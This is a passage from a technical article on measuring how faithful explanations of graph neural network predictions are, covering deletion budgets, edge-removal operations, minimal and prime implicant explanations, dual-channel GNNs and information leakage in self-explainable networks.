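where $\binom{n}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ edges from $n$. On the line graph with $b = 1$, the chance is 1 for the perfect explanation and only 1 in 100 for an explanation with 99 surplus edges. This is Proposition 3: under a constant budget, necessity depends on the number of irrelevant edges.

The deletion budget must not grow with the size of the explanation. The table shows the chance, calculated from the formulas, of deleting at least one relevant edge from explanations that each contain five.

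| Edges in the explanation | Each edge deleted with probability 0.1 | 10% of the explanation deleted | Three edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Only the constant budget clearly penalises the largest explanation. A budget proportional to the explanation's size gives nearly the same result as independent deletion once there are more than a few edges.

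Making the budget proportional to the size of the input graph causes a different problem, because the same explanation can then get different scores in graphs of different sizes. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of an explanation with two edges, only one of which is relevant. In a graph with 10 edges, a 10% budget deletes one of the explanation's edges, so the chance of deleting the relevant one is 1/2. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both, so the chance is 1. They therefore set the budget as a fraction of the average graph size in the dataset, so that it is the same for every graph.

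One experiment compared the new score with robust fidelity plus on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, once with the top 30% of edges and once with the top 90%. Robust fidelity plus deleted each edge of the explanation with probability 0.3, while the new score deleted a number of edges equal to 30% of the average number in a graph.

| Necessity score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
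| Robust fidelity plus | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Fixed budget | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Tripling the explanation's size slightly improved its necessity under the old score but lowered it by 20 points under the new one. The same pattern appeared with budgets of 3%, 5% and 10%, and for LECI and GSAT on both Motif2 and a collection of molecules from laboratory tests.

These settings are unusually severe for the small explanation. In an average-sized graph, which has 30 edges, the top 30% and a 30% budget are both nine edges, so the new score deletes the whole explanation and is no different from fidelity plus. This happens whenever the explanation is no larger than the budget, so the score can't detect surplus edges in very small explanations. The main experiments mostly avoid the problem by using a budget of 5%. A constant budget also removes a larger share of a small molecule than of a large one, so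 scores for individual graphs in a varied dataset are still hard to compare.

### Two ways to delete an edge

Even a full description of $d$, $p_R$ and $p_C$ can leave a score ambiguous. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two operations that researchers call deletion. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph, and the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

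Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, and a test removes two of the edges. The remaining message gets a weight of 1 under structural deletion but keeps its weight of 1/3 under suppression, so the two operations give different outputs even though the same message remains. In a GIN, which adds up the messages, the two operations give the same output. They generally differ in a GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, and in GATv2, whose attention weights depend on the other edges.

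Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank each graph's edges twice, once for each operation. They removed up to half the edges, starting with the highest ranked, and measured the drop in the network's raw score for its predicted class. For GINs on nine datasets, the two operations gave the same result to within about 0.00001, as the theory predicts. For GCNs and GATv2 networks, how the two rankings compared depended on which operation was used to remove the edges in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine of these, each ranking did better under the operation used to build it.

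A benchmark can therefore favour an explainer simply because both use the same kind of deletion. In a widely used software library, GNNExplainer's mask scales messages after the network has counted the neighbours, so it corresponds to suppression. Keeping GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and changing only the scoring operation clearly changed the result in 7 of the 11 combinations. The team calls this part of the study exploratory because repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced quite different rankings.

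Whether the test removes a whole bond also matters. GNNs usually represent a bond as two directed edges, one for each direction of message passing. For GCNs on BA-2Motifs, there was clear evidence that the choice of operation affected the comparison when each pair of edges was treated as one bond, but not when the two edges were ranked and removed separately.

### Reporting and auditing a score

Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a bank that certifies its explanations as faithful must disclose the settings used to compute the score. Otherwise, the bank could try several perturbations and publish only the highest score. Settings chosen in good faith can also raise a score. In the paper's main experiments, the combined score is the best of three values, for explanations with the top 30%, 60% and 90% of edges. Testing a single size would tend to give a lower score for the same network. Di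 Mauro and colleagues would add to the disclosed settings the type of deletion, the output measured, the class it refers to, and whether the test removes one direction of a bond or both.

One defence of the existing scores is that researchers mostly use them to compare methods. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares explanations at matched sizes under one perturbation protocol, and treats the scores only as comparative measures. Matching the sizes reduces the problem in Proposition 2, because if two explanations are the same size, the one with more irrelevant edges must have fewer relevant ones. But it doesn't help an auditor who has only one explanation to judge, and which method scores best may still depend on the protocol.

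A stronger defence is that different scores suit different purposes. Azzolin and colleagues accept this for much of the template. They recommend strict settings, which allow any change to the complement, including additions, for high-stakes decisions and for networks that may face deliberate manipulation. Deletions alone may be enough when only small changes are likely. A divergence over all labels makes sense when the user cares about the order of the less likely classes, while the difference in one probability makes sense when only the top prediction matters.

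Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, develop the defence for machine learning in general. They argue that the scores share a standard, whether the explanation makes a true claim about the model, but that the explanation alone doesn't determine what that claim is. A highlighted subgraph could mean that the prediction depends on these edges, or that these edges are enough to produce it. These claims need different tests, so better measurement would not make the scores converge. Whoever chooses a test has to justify it by how the explanation will be used.

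Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and forbids leaving out a principal reason. This rules out a notice that merely sounds sensible, which narrows the choice of faithfulness score but doesn't settle it. The guidance gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark and the other with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the notices' two purposes, to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, both affect what an accurate notice must disclose.

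This defence works well against Proposition 1 but less well against Proposition 2. Fidelity plus can be a valid test of whether a prediction depends on something in the explanation. That may be enough for an auditor who is mainly worried about omissions and can tolerate a few surplus edges. It can't show that an explanation contains only what the network used, which is what a chemist looking for the active part of a molecule needs to know. If the lender justifies the score by its purpose, it has to state that purpose before seeing the results.

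The average in the template is a further weakness for that auditor. Suppose one altered graph in 50 completely reverses the prediction, with a divergence of 1, and the other 49 change nothing. Suf is 0.02 and the normalised score is 0.98, although the one reversal proves that the explanation is not strictly sufficient. In later work, Azzolin and colleagues therefore reject an explanation if any of up to 50 altered graphs changes the label. Even under this rule, existing scores differ greatly in how many deliberately false explanations they detect.

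## Can a faithful explanation be small and informative?

A necessity score that penalises surplus edges is useful only if part of the graph has no effect on the network's output. Many GNNs are designed so that every difference between two graphs changes the output, even if only slightly. A strictly faithful explanation of such a network has to include the whole graph.

### Why expressive networks depend on every edge

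A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Whether a round of message passing is injective depends largely on how it merges the neighbours' vectors. Suppose carbon has the features (1, 0) and nitrogen (0, 1). Averaging gives (0.5, 0.5) both for an atom with one carbon and one nitrogen neighbour and for an atom with two of each, so it isn't injective. Summing gives (1, 1) and (2, 2), which record the number of neighbours of each element. GINs sum the messages for this reason, then apply a small neural network that can keep different sums distinct.

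Injectivity matters because it allows a GNN to match the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, an older procedure for checking whether two graphs differ. The test gives every node a label, then in each round replaces it with a code for that label and the multiset of the neighbours' labels. If the codes occur in different numbers in the two graphs, the graphs differ. A round of message passing has the same form, so a GNN whose rounds never give different inputs the same output can distinguish any graphs that the test can. Both fail on some pairs, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two separate triangles of the same nodes, because every node in either graph has two identical neighbours.

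In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues prove that this power makes strict faithfulness uninformative. Their Proposition 4 covers tasks with two labels and tests that only remove elements. For an injective GNN with $L$ layers:

- In node classification with purely local rounds, an explanation of the prediction for node $u$ is strictly faithful if and only if it is the L-hop neighbourhood of $u$.
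- In graph classification, an explanation is strictly faithful if and only if it is the whole graph.

For graph classification, the result follows from counting neighbours. After one injective round, each node's vector determines how many neighbours it has. Deleting an edge lowers the sum of these counts by two, so at least one vector must change. If the later rounds, the readout and the final layer are also injective, they preserve the difference, and the predicted probability changes. Deleting a node also changes the probability, because it changes the number of vectors. An explanation that omits any node or edge is therefore not strictly sufficient. The whole graph is strictly sufficient because it omits nothing, and strictly necessary because every deletion from it changes the output. This argument covers only deletions, since rearranging a ring of six nodes into two triangles would leave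 the output unchanged.

For node classification, the final vector of $u$ encodes every route of up to $L$ steps that starts at $u$. Deleting an edge on any of these routes changes the vector, while deleting any other edge has no effect. An explanation must therefore contain exactly the edges on these routes. These routes exclude edges between two nodes that are both $L$ steps from $u$, because a message over such an edge would need one more round to reach $u$.

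Strictly faithful explanations can be enormous. If each account in a payment network trades with 50 others, a two-layer GNN's prediction for one account can depend on about 2,500 accounts, and a strictly faithful explanation has to list them all. These explanations can also be the same whatever the network's weights are. If the ADRB2 network that learned a shortcut were injective, its strictly faithful explanation would be the whole molecule. The same would be true of an injective network that had learned the full rule or had random weights. Azzolin and colleagues call this a trade-off between how expressive a network is and how informative its faithful explanations can be.

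A trained network may not be exactly injective, since rounding or an activation function can merge two nearly equal values. But a less expressive network doesn't necessarily have a better explanation. If a one-layer GNN averages the messages from two identical neighbours, deleting either neighbour leaves the average unchanged, but deleting both changes it. No strictly faithful explanation exists, as with the molecule that had two nitrobenzene structures.

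### Settling for nearly faithful explanations

Azzolin and colleagues suggest in a footnote giving up strict faithfulness and looking for an explanation that is faithful enough and smaller than everything the network used. If deleting a distant carbon lowers the toxicity probability from 0.9700 to 0.9699 and deleting the nitro group lowers it to 0.03, a chemist would not want the carbon in the explanation. Post-hoc explainers and numerical faithfulness scores already work on this basis.

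The reply is reasonable, but it means that an explanation contains whatever passes a threshold set by the user, rather than all and only what the network relied on. Tolerances of 0.01 and 0.05 can give different explanations of the same prediction, and nothing in the network makes one of them correct. Small effects can also add up. If twenty omitted bonds each contribute 0.01 to the probability, a test that deletes one at a time with a tolerance of 0.02 will allow all of them to be left out, although together they may account for 0.20. Similarly, if gender moves the probability of repayment in a lender's network by 0.02, that could be small enough to leave out of every explanation an auditor sees and still decide many borderline applications.

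A less arbitrary relaxation is to count only changes in the predicted label, which requires no threshold. The distant carbon then drops out of the explanation unless the prediction was very close to the decision boundary. Even so, the smallest explanation and the faithful one are often different subgraphs.

### What self-explainable networks select

Proposition 4 doesn't apply to modular GNNs. Their extractor discards part of the graph before the classifier runs, so the network as a whole need not be injective. Suppose the extractor selects exactly the nitrobenzene, however the rest of the molecule changes, and the classifier receives nothing else. Then changes to the rest of the molecule leave the output exactly the same, and the explanation is strictly sufficient. If the classifier is also injective, every deletion inside the nitrobenzene that alters the classifier's input changes the output.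 A small and strictly faithful explanation is therefore possible in principle.

Whether training leads to such an explanation is a separate matter. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues identify what several common training objectives actually favour, which they call minimal explanations. With $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ again for the predicted label, a subgraph $R$ of $G$ is a minimal explanation if

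$$\hat{y}(R) = \hat{y}(G) \quad \text{and no } R' \subseteq G \text{ with } |R'| < |R| \text{ has } \hat{y}(R') = \hat{y}(G)$$

It is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label when nothing else is present.

The theorem covers GISST, GSAT and two related designs, LRI and GMT. It assumes that the network predicts perfectly and that the extractor produces hard scores. Under these assumptions, the objective reaches its lowest value exactly when the extractor returns a minimal explanation for every graph. For GISST, this is because perfect accuracy fixes the cross-entropy at its minimum and hard scores make the entropy term zero. That leaves only the size penalty to minimize, which is lowest when the explanation has the fewest edges.

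For GSAT, the two hard values must be 1 and the prior $r$ rather than 1 and 0. Only edges with a score of 1 then add to the penalty, so the explanation with the fewest edges again has the lowest total. With the default prior, a score of 0 adds more to the penalty than a score of 1, so hard scores of 0 and 1 would favour the largest explanation.

Real networks meet neither assumption exactly, and the theorem describes the best possible solution, not the one gradient descent finds. The theorem also doesn't cover designs that optimise for something other than size, such as DIR. Azzolin and colleagues expect it to extend to many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer, because these explainers also look for a small subgraph that accounts for the prediction.

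Logicians have an older and stricter notion. A prime implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that guarantees the formula is true and from which no condition can be dropped. Applied to a graph, a subgraph $R$ is a prime implicant explanation if

$$\hat{y}(G') = \hat{y}(G) \quad \text{for every } G' \text{ with } R \subseteq G' \subseteq G$$

and no smaller part of $R$ has the same property. A minimal explanation only has to get the right label by itself. A prime implicant explanation has to fix the label whatever else of the input remains.

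### One triangle and two rules

Two networks both give a positive label to a triangle with nodes a, b and c. One labels a graph positive if it has an edge, and the other does so if every node has at least one edge.

The edge ab is a minimal explanation for both networks because, on its own with its two nodes, it contains an edge and has no isolated node. This comparison leaves out the empty graph, which also has no isolated node. A user who sees the edge ab can't tell which rule the network follows, even though the two networks would give opposite labels to a graph with one edge and one isolated node. In the lay summary of their published paper, Azzolin and colleagues describe this failure, saying that self-explainable GNNs may give the same explanation for different reasons.

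The prime implicant explanations do differ. Under "there is an edge", one edge is enough, because putting back any other part of the triangle can't remove it. Under "no node is isolated", each prime implicant explanation has two edges. Any two edges touch all three nodes, so the label stays positive whatever else is put back. With only one edge, putting back the third node without its edges makes the label negative.

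Measuring faithfulness leads to a third answer. The table shows how many deletions change the label when a test can delete any combination of edges but no nodes. The last column shows the combined score from Azzolin and colleagues' template, with every combination of edges equally likely to be deleted.

| Rule | Explanation | Deletions outside it that change the label | Deletions inside it that change the label | Combined score |
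|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an edge | One edge | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| There is an edge | Two edges | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| There is an edge | Whole triangle | none possible | 1 of 7 | 0.23 |
| No node is isolated | One edge | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| No node is isolated | Two edges | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.44 |
| No node is isolated | Whole triangle | none possible | 4 of 7 | 0.61 |

Under the rule "there is an edge", the single edge is perfectly sufficient, but its necessity is zero because the other two edges keep the label positive when it is removed. The paper uses this example to prove that a minimal explanation can have zero faithfulness, even for a trivial task. Only the whole triangle has any necessity. It also has the highest combined score under both rules, so the most faithful explanation is no better than the minimal one for telling the rules apart.

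The problem is worse in larger graphs. With 30 edges, the label changes only if the test deletes all 30. Azzolin and colleagues recommend elsewhere that necessity be measured with a fixed budget of deletions. With a budget of three edges, 27 would remain, and every explanation would score zero, including the whole graph.

### Why sufficiency and necessity pull apart

Azzolin and colleagues trace the conflict to the number of prime implicant explanations, each of which is enough on its own to fix the predicted label. An explanation is as sufficient as possible if and only if it contains one of them. Its necessity is above zero if and only if it shares at least one element with every prime implicant explanation of the input graph, provided that the test can delete any combination of the explanation's elements. If it shared nothing with one of them, deleting its elements would leave that one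 intact, and the label would not change.

For the molecule with two nitro groups, a minimal explanation shows one cause and omits the other. Such an omission is more serious when a lender's network refuses credit to anyone who has a low income or belongs to a protected group. If both are true of an applicant, an explanation that shows only low income can be minimal and a prime implicant. The applicant might raise their income and be refused again. A necessity test would reveal the discrimination, because removing the low income would not change the decision. A list of all the prime implicant explanations would also reveal it, if computing that list were feasible.

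### Where minimal explanations are enough

For rules that depend only on the presence of a motif, such as "the molecule contains a nitro group", the smallest subgraph that explains a positive example is as informative as a prime implicant explanation. Let $R$ be the smallest part of a toxic molecule that gets the label "toxic" on its own. $R$ must contain the nitro group. Putting back other atoms and bonds can't remove the group, so every part of the molecule that contains $R$ also gets the label, and no part smaller than $R$ does. $R$ is therefore also a prime implicant explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for positive examples of existential rules, which state that certain nodes and edges exist.

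A prime implicant explanation isn't always minimal. Suppose a graph is positive if it contains a triangle or a five-node cycle. In a graph with both, each is a prime implicant explanation, but only the triangle is minimal because it is smaller. If the label depends on a single motif, all copies of it have the same size, so the two notions agree.

Much of the research on planted motifs and functional groups falls into this family, which helps explain why minimal explanations look so good there. But the agreement covers only positive predictions. A molecule without a nitro group gets the label "non-toxic", and so does every fragment of it, down to a single atom. The reason for the label is that the whole molecule lacks a nitro group, and no subgraph can show that. Prime implicant explanations can also omit an absence that the rule requires. If the rule is "a nitro group and no amino group",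 the explanation of a positive molecule is just the nitro group, because no part of the molecule contains an amino group that could reverse the label.

### The size and cost of stricter explanations

Outside this family, prime implicant explanations are more informative than minimal ones, but they can be prohibitively large, so Azzolin and colleagues advise against making it a general goal to train the extractor to find them. For example, a prime implicant explanation for "no node is isolated" has to touch every node. Each edge touches only two nodes, so the explanation for a graph of 1,000 nodes needs at least 500 edges.

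Rules that compare quantities are just as awkward. Suppose a network labels graphs by whether they have more red or more blue nodes, and one graph has 60 red and 40 blue. A single red node gets the label "red" on its own, so it is a minimal explanation, but it reveals almost nothing. A prime implicant explanation needs 41 red nodes, enough to outnumber the blue nodes even if all 40 remain. Any 41 of the 60 will do, so there are about two quadrillion such explanations for a rule that can be stated in half a sentence.

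Small sets of edges that fix the prediction are also hard to find. To confirm that 6 edges of a 30-edge graph do so, a direct check has to run the network with every combination of the other 24 edges, or almost 17 million graphs. If the network were known to follow a motif rule, one run on the 6 edges would be enough, but a user who knew that would hardly need the explanation. The same difficulty arises outside graphs. Finding the smallest set of features that fixes a prediction is NP-hard even for a decision tree, meaning no efficient general method is known, and it is harder still for a neural network. Researchers in that area have relaxed the definition so that the selected features only need to fix the prediction in most cases, which again raises the question of how much is enough.

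### Adding a readable rule

The red and blue nodes suggest a different solution. The faithful explanation is short, but it isn't a subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose dual-channel GNNs, which combine an ordinary self-explainable GNN $f_1$ with a simple model $f_2$ that people can read:

$$f(G) = \text{aggr}\left(f_1(G),\ f_2(G)\right) \qquad f_2(G) = \sigma\left(W \sum_{u} x_u\right)$$

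The simple model adds up the features $x_u$ of all the nodes, multiplies the total by a table of weights $W$, and uses $\sigma$ to turn the result into a number between 0 and 1 for each class. If red nodes have the features (1, 0) and blue nodes (0, 1), the sum is just the two counts. Weights of $w$ and $-w$ then give

$$\sigma\left(w\,(n_{\text{red}} - n_{\text{blue}})\right)$$

which is above 0.5 exactly when red nodes are in the majority. Training keeps most of the weights in $W$ small, so the user can read the few large ones as a rule.

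The function aggr is a small neural network that learns how much each channel matters. Its first layer uses attention to pick out the relevant inputs and penalises the others. Training gradually pushes the channels' outputs towards 0 or 1. Azzolin and colleagues train all the parts together and count a channel as used if its importance is at least 0.1.

They built two synthetic datasets. RedBlueNodes is the majority task. In TopoFeature, a graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. The third synthetic dataset is GOODMotif, a benchmark of planted motifs. The five real datasets are MUTAG, SST2, MNIST superpixels and two more collections of molecules, AIDS and BBBP. The task in BBBP is to predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The table gives average results for GSAT with and without the second channel, as percentages. The metric is the F1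 score for AIDS, AUC-ROC for BBBP and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | Ordinary GIN | GSAT | Dual-channel GSAT | Channel used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 99 | 99 | 100 | rule |
| TopoFeature | 96 | 99 | 100 | both |
| GOODMotif | 93 | 93 | 93 | subgraph |
| AIDS | 96 | 97 | 99 | rule |
| MUTAG | 81 | 79 | 79 | subgraph |
| BBBP | 68 | 66 | 65 | subgraph (nine runs of ten) |
| SST2 | 88 | 86 | 87 | rule |
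| MNIST superpixels | 92 | 94 | 94 | subgraph |

The second channel barely changes accuracy. The gains on AIDS and SST2 are no larger than the variation between training runs, and the ordinary GIN still does slightly better on SST2. More interestingly, the network relied on the appropriate channel in all three synthetic tasks. The team checked this by setting each channel's output to zero. On RedBlueNodes, accuracy stayed at 100% without the subgraph channel and fell to 50%, or chance, without the rule. On GOODMotif, removing the rule made no difference, but removing the subgraph channel lowered accuracy from 93% to 34%. On TopoFeature, the network needed both. This tests whether whole channels are necessary, and it avoids the strange graphs that deleting edges produces.

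The second channel also makes the explanations smaller. In TopoFeature, a subgraph that accounts for a positive label has to contain the cycle and two red nodes, which may be far apart. In the dual-channel network, the rule gives a high output when there are at least two red nodes, so the subgraph channel only has to recognise the cycle. In the paper's illustrations, the subgraph channel's high scores are concentrated on the cycle, whereas a plain self-explainable GNN spreads them more widely. On RedBlueNodes, the weights reproduced the majority rule, which the highlighted subgraphs did not show.

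Separating the two kinds of pattern generally helped on unfamiliar graphs as well. When the TopoFeature test graphs had more nodes or different bases, adding the rule channel to SMGNN raised accuracy from 55% to 93% on one test set and from 75% to 98% on the other. For GSAT, accuracy rose from 81% to 87% on one and fell from 87% to 86% on the other. On GOODMotif, where the network wasn't supposed to need the rule, the rule channel raised SMGNN's accuracy from 65% to 82% on one unfamiliar test set but lowered it from 62% to 43% on the other. Azzolin and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of networks trained without a method for handling new domains.

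On real data, knowing which channel a network uses is informative in itself. A further experiment on the AIDS dataset matched an earlier finding that a GNN can reach a perfect score with a simple rule about the number of atoms. A chemist who saw only a highlighted fragment would look for a chemical reason that isn't there. But the choice of channel isn't always stable. When GISST replaced SMGNN as the subgraph channel, different training runs on AIDS and SST2 relied on different channels and performed equally well, so an explanation of one trained network may not hold for another trained on the same data.

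The rule is also only as readable as the features. A person can understand a count of red nodes or nitrogen atoms. But in SST2, each word's features are a long list of numbers computed by a language model, and no one could check a rule made of weights on the sum of those lists.

This version doesn't solve the problem of the triangle either. Adding up node features ignores the edges, so the simple model can't represent "no node is isolated" unless the features already record each node's number of neighbours. The subgraph channel has to learn that rule, and its objective still favours a single edge as the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues present the linear model as a starting point and suggest replacing it with a more capable one, such as a method that extracts logical rules. A richer rule could describe more of what the network does, but it would take longer to read.

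## Does the prediction use only the displayed subgraph?

The case for built-in explanations depends on the classifier receiving only the selected subgraph. Otherwise, a self-explainable GNN can highlight a nitro group while its prediction depends partly on the rest of the molecule. A dual-channel GNN has the same weakness, because one of its channels is an ordinary self-explainable GNN.

### Explanations compared with random subgraphs

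Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this assumption in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*. They trained GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, a prototype model that compares individual nodes with learned patterns. The two versions, P and T, are named after the image models they adapt. The datasets were MUTAG, BBBP, BA-2Motifs and BaMS. BaMS contains 1,000 random graphs with various combinations of a house, a wheel and a grid attached. A graph is positive if it has exactly two of the three.

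The team used three scores between 0 and 1. Unfaithfulness was the KL divergence rescaled as $1 - e^{-KL}$, and the two fidelity scores measured how often a deletion changed whether the prediction was correct. As a baseline, they also computed every score for a random subgraph of the same size. The table gives some of the results, averaged over five training runs.

| Network and dataset | Unfaithfulness, explanation / random (lower is better) | Fidelity minus, explanation / random (lower is better) | Fidelity plus, explanation / random (higher is better) |
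|---|---|---|---|
| GISST, BBBP | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| GISST, BA-2Motifs | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| ProtGNN, MUTAG | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| PIGNN P, BA-2Motifs | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| PIGNN T, BA-2Motifs | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |

Across the study, random subgraphs did at least as well as the explanations in 15 of 42 comparisons, including five ties. The explanations scored worse than random subgraphs on all three measures in two cases, GISST on BBBP and PIGNN P on BA-2Motifs, although PIGNN P classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly. On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations had an unfaithfulness of 0.00, the best possible value, but random subgraphs did too, so the network's probabilities barely changed whichever fragment it received.

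These results don't prove that information leaked from the complement, because the variation between runs was large (0.15 for GISST's unfaithfulness on BBBP) and the test fed each fragment back through the whole network, including the extractor. On BaMS, PIGNN P had a fidelity of 0.54 in both directions for both explanations and random subgraphs, with no variation between runs. This would happen if the network gave every fragment the same label, in which case the scores would not depend on the explanations. Christiansen and colleagues suggest another possible cause for the prototype models. These models' explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but become unfaithful when the method translates a prototype back into nodes and edges.

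Azzolin and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that classifiers seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations, but that is true of only some networks and datasets, not most. Their own experiments confirmed the broader finding that a self-explainable GNN can be highly accurate and still have a low faithfulness score. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) also uses a random baseline, replacing the concepts that a model retrieves as its explanation with random ones. If accuracy stays high, the model is probably passing information about the label through the concepts' activation scores, regardless of what the concepts mean.

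### Four routes from the complement to the classifier

Azzolin and colleagues identify four properties of common designs that let the complement influence the prediction. All four can occur on a line of three nodes, a–b–c, with features 1, 2 and 4. The network displays the edge ab, so node c and the edge bc are in the complement. In each round, each node multiplies its neighbours' values by the edges' relevance scores and adds the results to its own value. If the classifier uses only what the network displays, changing c's feature from 4 to 10 should not affect the prediction.

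**Soft scores.** Suppose the edge ab has a relevance score of 0.9 and bc has 0.2. After one round, b's value is 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.7, and changing c to 10 raises it to 4.9. Low-scoring edges can affect GSAT's predictions in the same way because it weights each edge by its estimated probability of selection, as *i-WiViG* (2025) describes. Hard scores of exactly 0 and 1 fix this by giving b a value of 3 whatever c is.

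The extractor runs its own message passing over the whole graph before it scores any edge. After one round, its value for b is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If the classifier starts from that value, removing the edge bc does not remove c's contribution to b. The classifier should start from the raw features, so that b is 2.

Even with hard scores and raw features, removing bc leaves c in the graph as a node without edges, so a readout that sums over all nodes still includes it. After one round, a and b each have a value of 3 and c has a value of 4, so the readout gives 10. Summing only over the explanation gives 6.

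**Aggregation beyond neighbours.** A virtual node connected to all the others would collect 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and send it back to a and b in the next round. The edge scores don't affect these messages. Letting nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours fixes this.

| Route | Value with c = 4 | Value with c = 10 | Value after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores (b after one round) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3 |
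| Extractor's vectors (b at the start) | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Sum over all nodes | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Virtual node (message to b) | 7 | 13 | no message |

Information can leak through any route left open, so the remedies work fully only in combination. The readout remedy in particular depends on hard scores. In practice, Azzolin and colleagues multiply each node's vector by the average score of its edges before summing, so with the soft scores above, c would still count with a weight of 0.2.

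### Closing the routes in three networks

Azzolin and colleagues added the missing remedies to GSAT, GISST and RAGE, another self-explainable GNN, which trains its parts by bilevel optimisation, with one training problem nested inside another. The classifiers of all three already used raw features, and only some versions of GSAT used a virtual node. None had hard scores or a readout restricted to the explanation, so the experiment tested those two changes. (The team tested all four on domain-invariant GNNs.)

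Each table cell gives accuracy, then the combined faithfulness score, both as percentages averaged over five training runs. Motif-Size uses the same motifs as Motif2, but its bases are larger in the separate test sets for unfamiliar data.

| Network | BaMS | Motif2 | Motif-Size | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 100 / 35 | 92 / 61 | 90 / 60 | 79 / 27 |
| GSAT, restricted readout | 100 / 35 | 92 / 63 | 90 / 65 | 80 / 33 |
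| GSAT, hard scores | 98 / 21 | 53 / 24 | 54 / 22 | 71 / 31 |
| GSAT, both | 99 / 24 | 57 / 37 | 56 / 29 | 73 / 33 |
| GISST | 100 / 25 | 92 / 53 | 92 / 50 | 84 / 23 |
| GISST, restricted readout | – | – | – | 85 / 27 |
| GISST, hard scores | – | – | – | 83 / 19 |
| GISST, both | – | – | – | 81 / 15 |
| RAGE | 96 / 33 | 83 / 64 | 74 / 63 | 82 / 33 |
| RAGE, restricted readout | 96 / 33 | 85 / 66 | 71 / 55 | 84 / 33 |
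| RAGE, hard scores | 97 / 46 | 85 / 65 | 78 / 65 | 84 / 46 |
| RAGE, both | 96 / 46 | 83 / 64 | 75 / 62 | 82 / 43 |

The restricted readout had a small and mostly harmless effect. It raised faithfulness in five of nine cases, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one. Most of these changes were within the variation between runs. Hard scores had much larger effects. They raised RAGE's faithfulness from 33 to 46 on both BaMS and BBBP without reducing its accuracy, but they cut GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%.

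Azzolin and colleagues didn't modify GISST on the synthetic graphs because every node had the same features, which made their changes ineffective. GISST scores an edge using only the features of its two nodes, so it must have given every edge in these graphs the same score and couldn't single out a subgraph. Its 100% accuracy on BaMS therefore came from the whole graph. Yet on Motif2 its explanation, an arbitrary set of edges, scored 53 for faithfulness, not far below GSAT's 61. The networks differ, so this is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that a score around 60 is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears.

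The combined score also can't show how much information leaked, because it falls when necessity is low as well as when leaks reduce sufficiency. The necessity test deletes only about 5% of an average graph's edges, or roughly two in BaMS, and a network may give nearly the same output after such a small change. Some BaMS graphs are negative because they contain no motif, and no subgraph can show that. GSAT's score of 35 on BaMS is therefore probably due in part to the task and the test.

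Hard scores also make the measurement less precise. The test takes the top 30%, 60% or 90% of edges as the explanation, but under hard scores many edges are tied at 1 or 0. The software breaks ties using a random ordering of each graph's edges. If half the edges have a score of 1, the top 30% is a random subset of the edges the classifier received, and the top 60% includes edges it never received.

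### Why exact zeros are hard to train

GSAT's accuracy under hard scores was also around 50% on the Motif2 training data, so the network failed to learn the task, rather than learning it and generalising badly.

Gradient descent adjusts each edge's score based on how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. If scores above 0.5 are rounded to 1 and the rest to 0, moving a score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the classifier's input. The gradient is therefore zero and provides no information about whether the edge would have helped. Azzolin and colleagues addressed this with a straight-through estimator. The network predicts with the rounded scores, but the training step adjusts the unrounded scores as if there had been no rounding.

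The resulting gradient is only a rough guide, because it estimates the effect of switching an edge on slightly, whereas the network can only switch it on completely. A chain of edges creates another difficulty. On the line a–b–c, the contribution of c to a after two rounds is

$$p_{ab}\,p_{bc}\,x_c$$

where $x_c$ is the feature of c. The gradient of this contribution with respect to $p_{bc}$ is $p_{ab}\,x_c$, which is zero if $p_{ab}$ is zero. The same holds with the two edges exchanged. If both are off, neither receives a signal through this route that it should come back on, even if the pair would be very useful. With soft scores of 0.1, the signal would be weak but not zero. A classifier that needs a complete house or cycle to recognise the class could plausibly fail in this way, if the extractor removes parts of the motif early in training.

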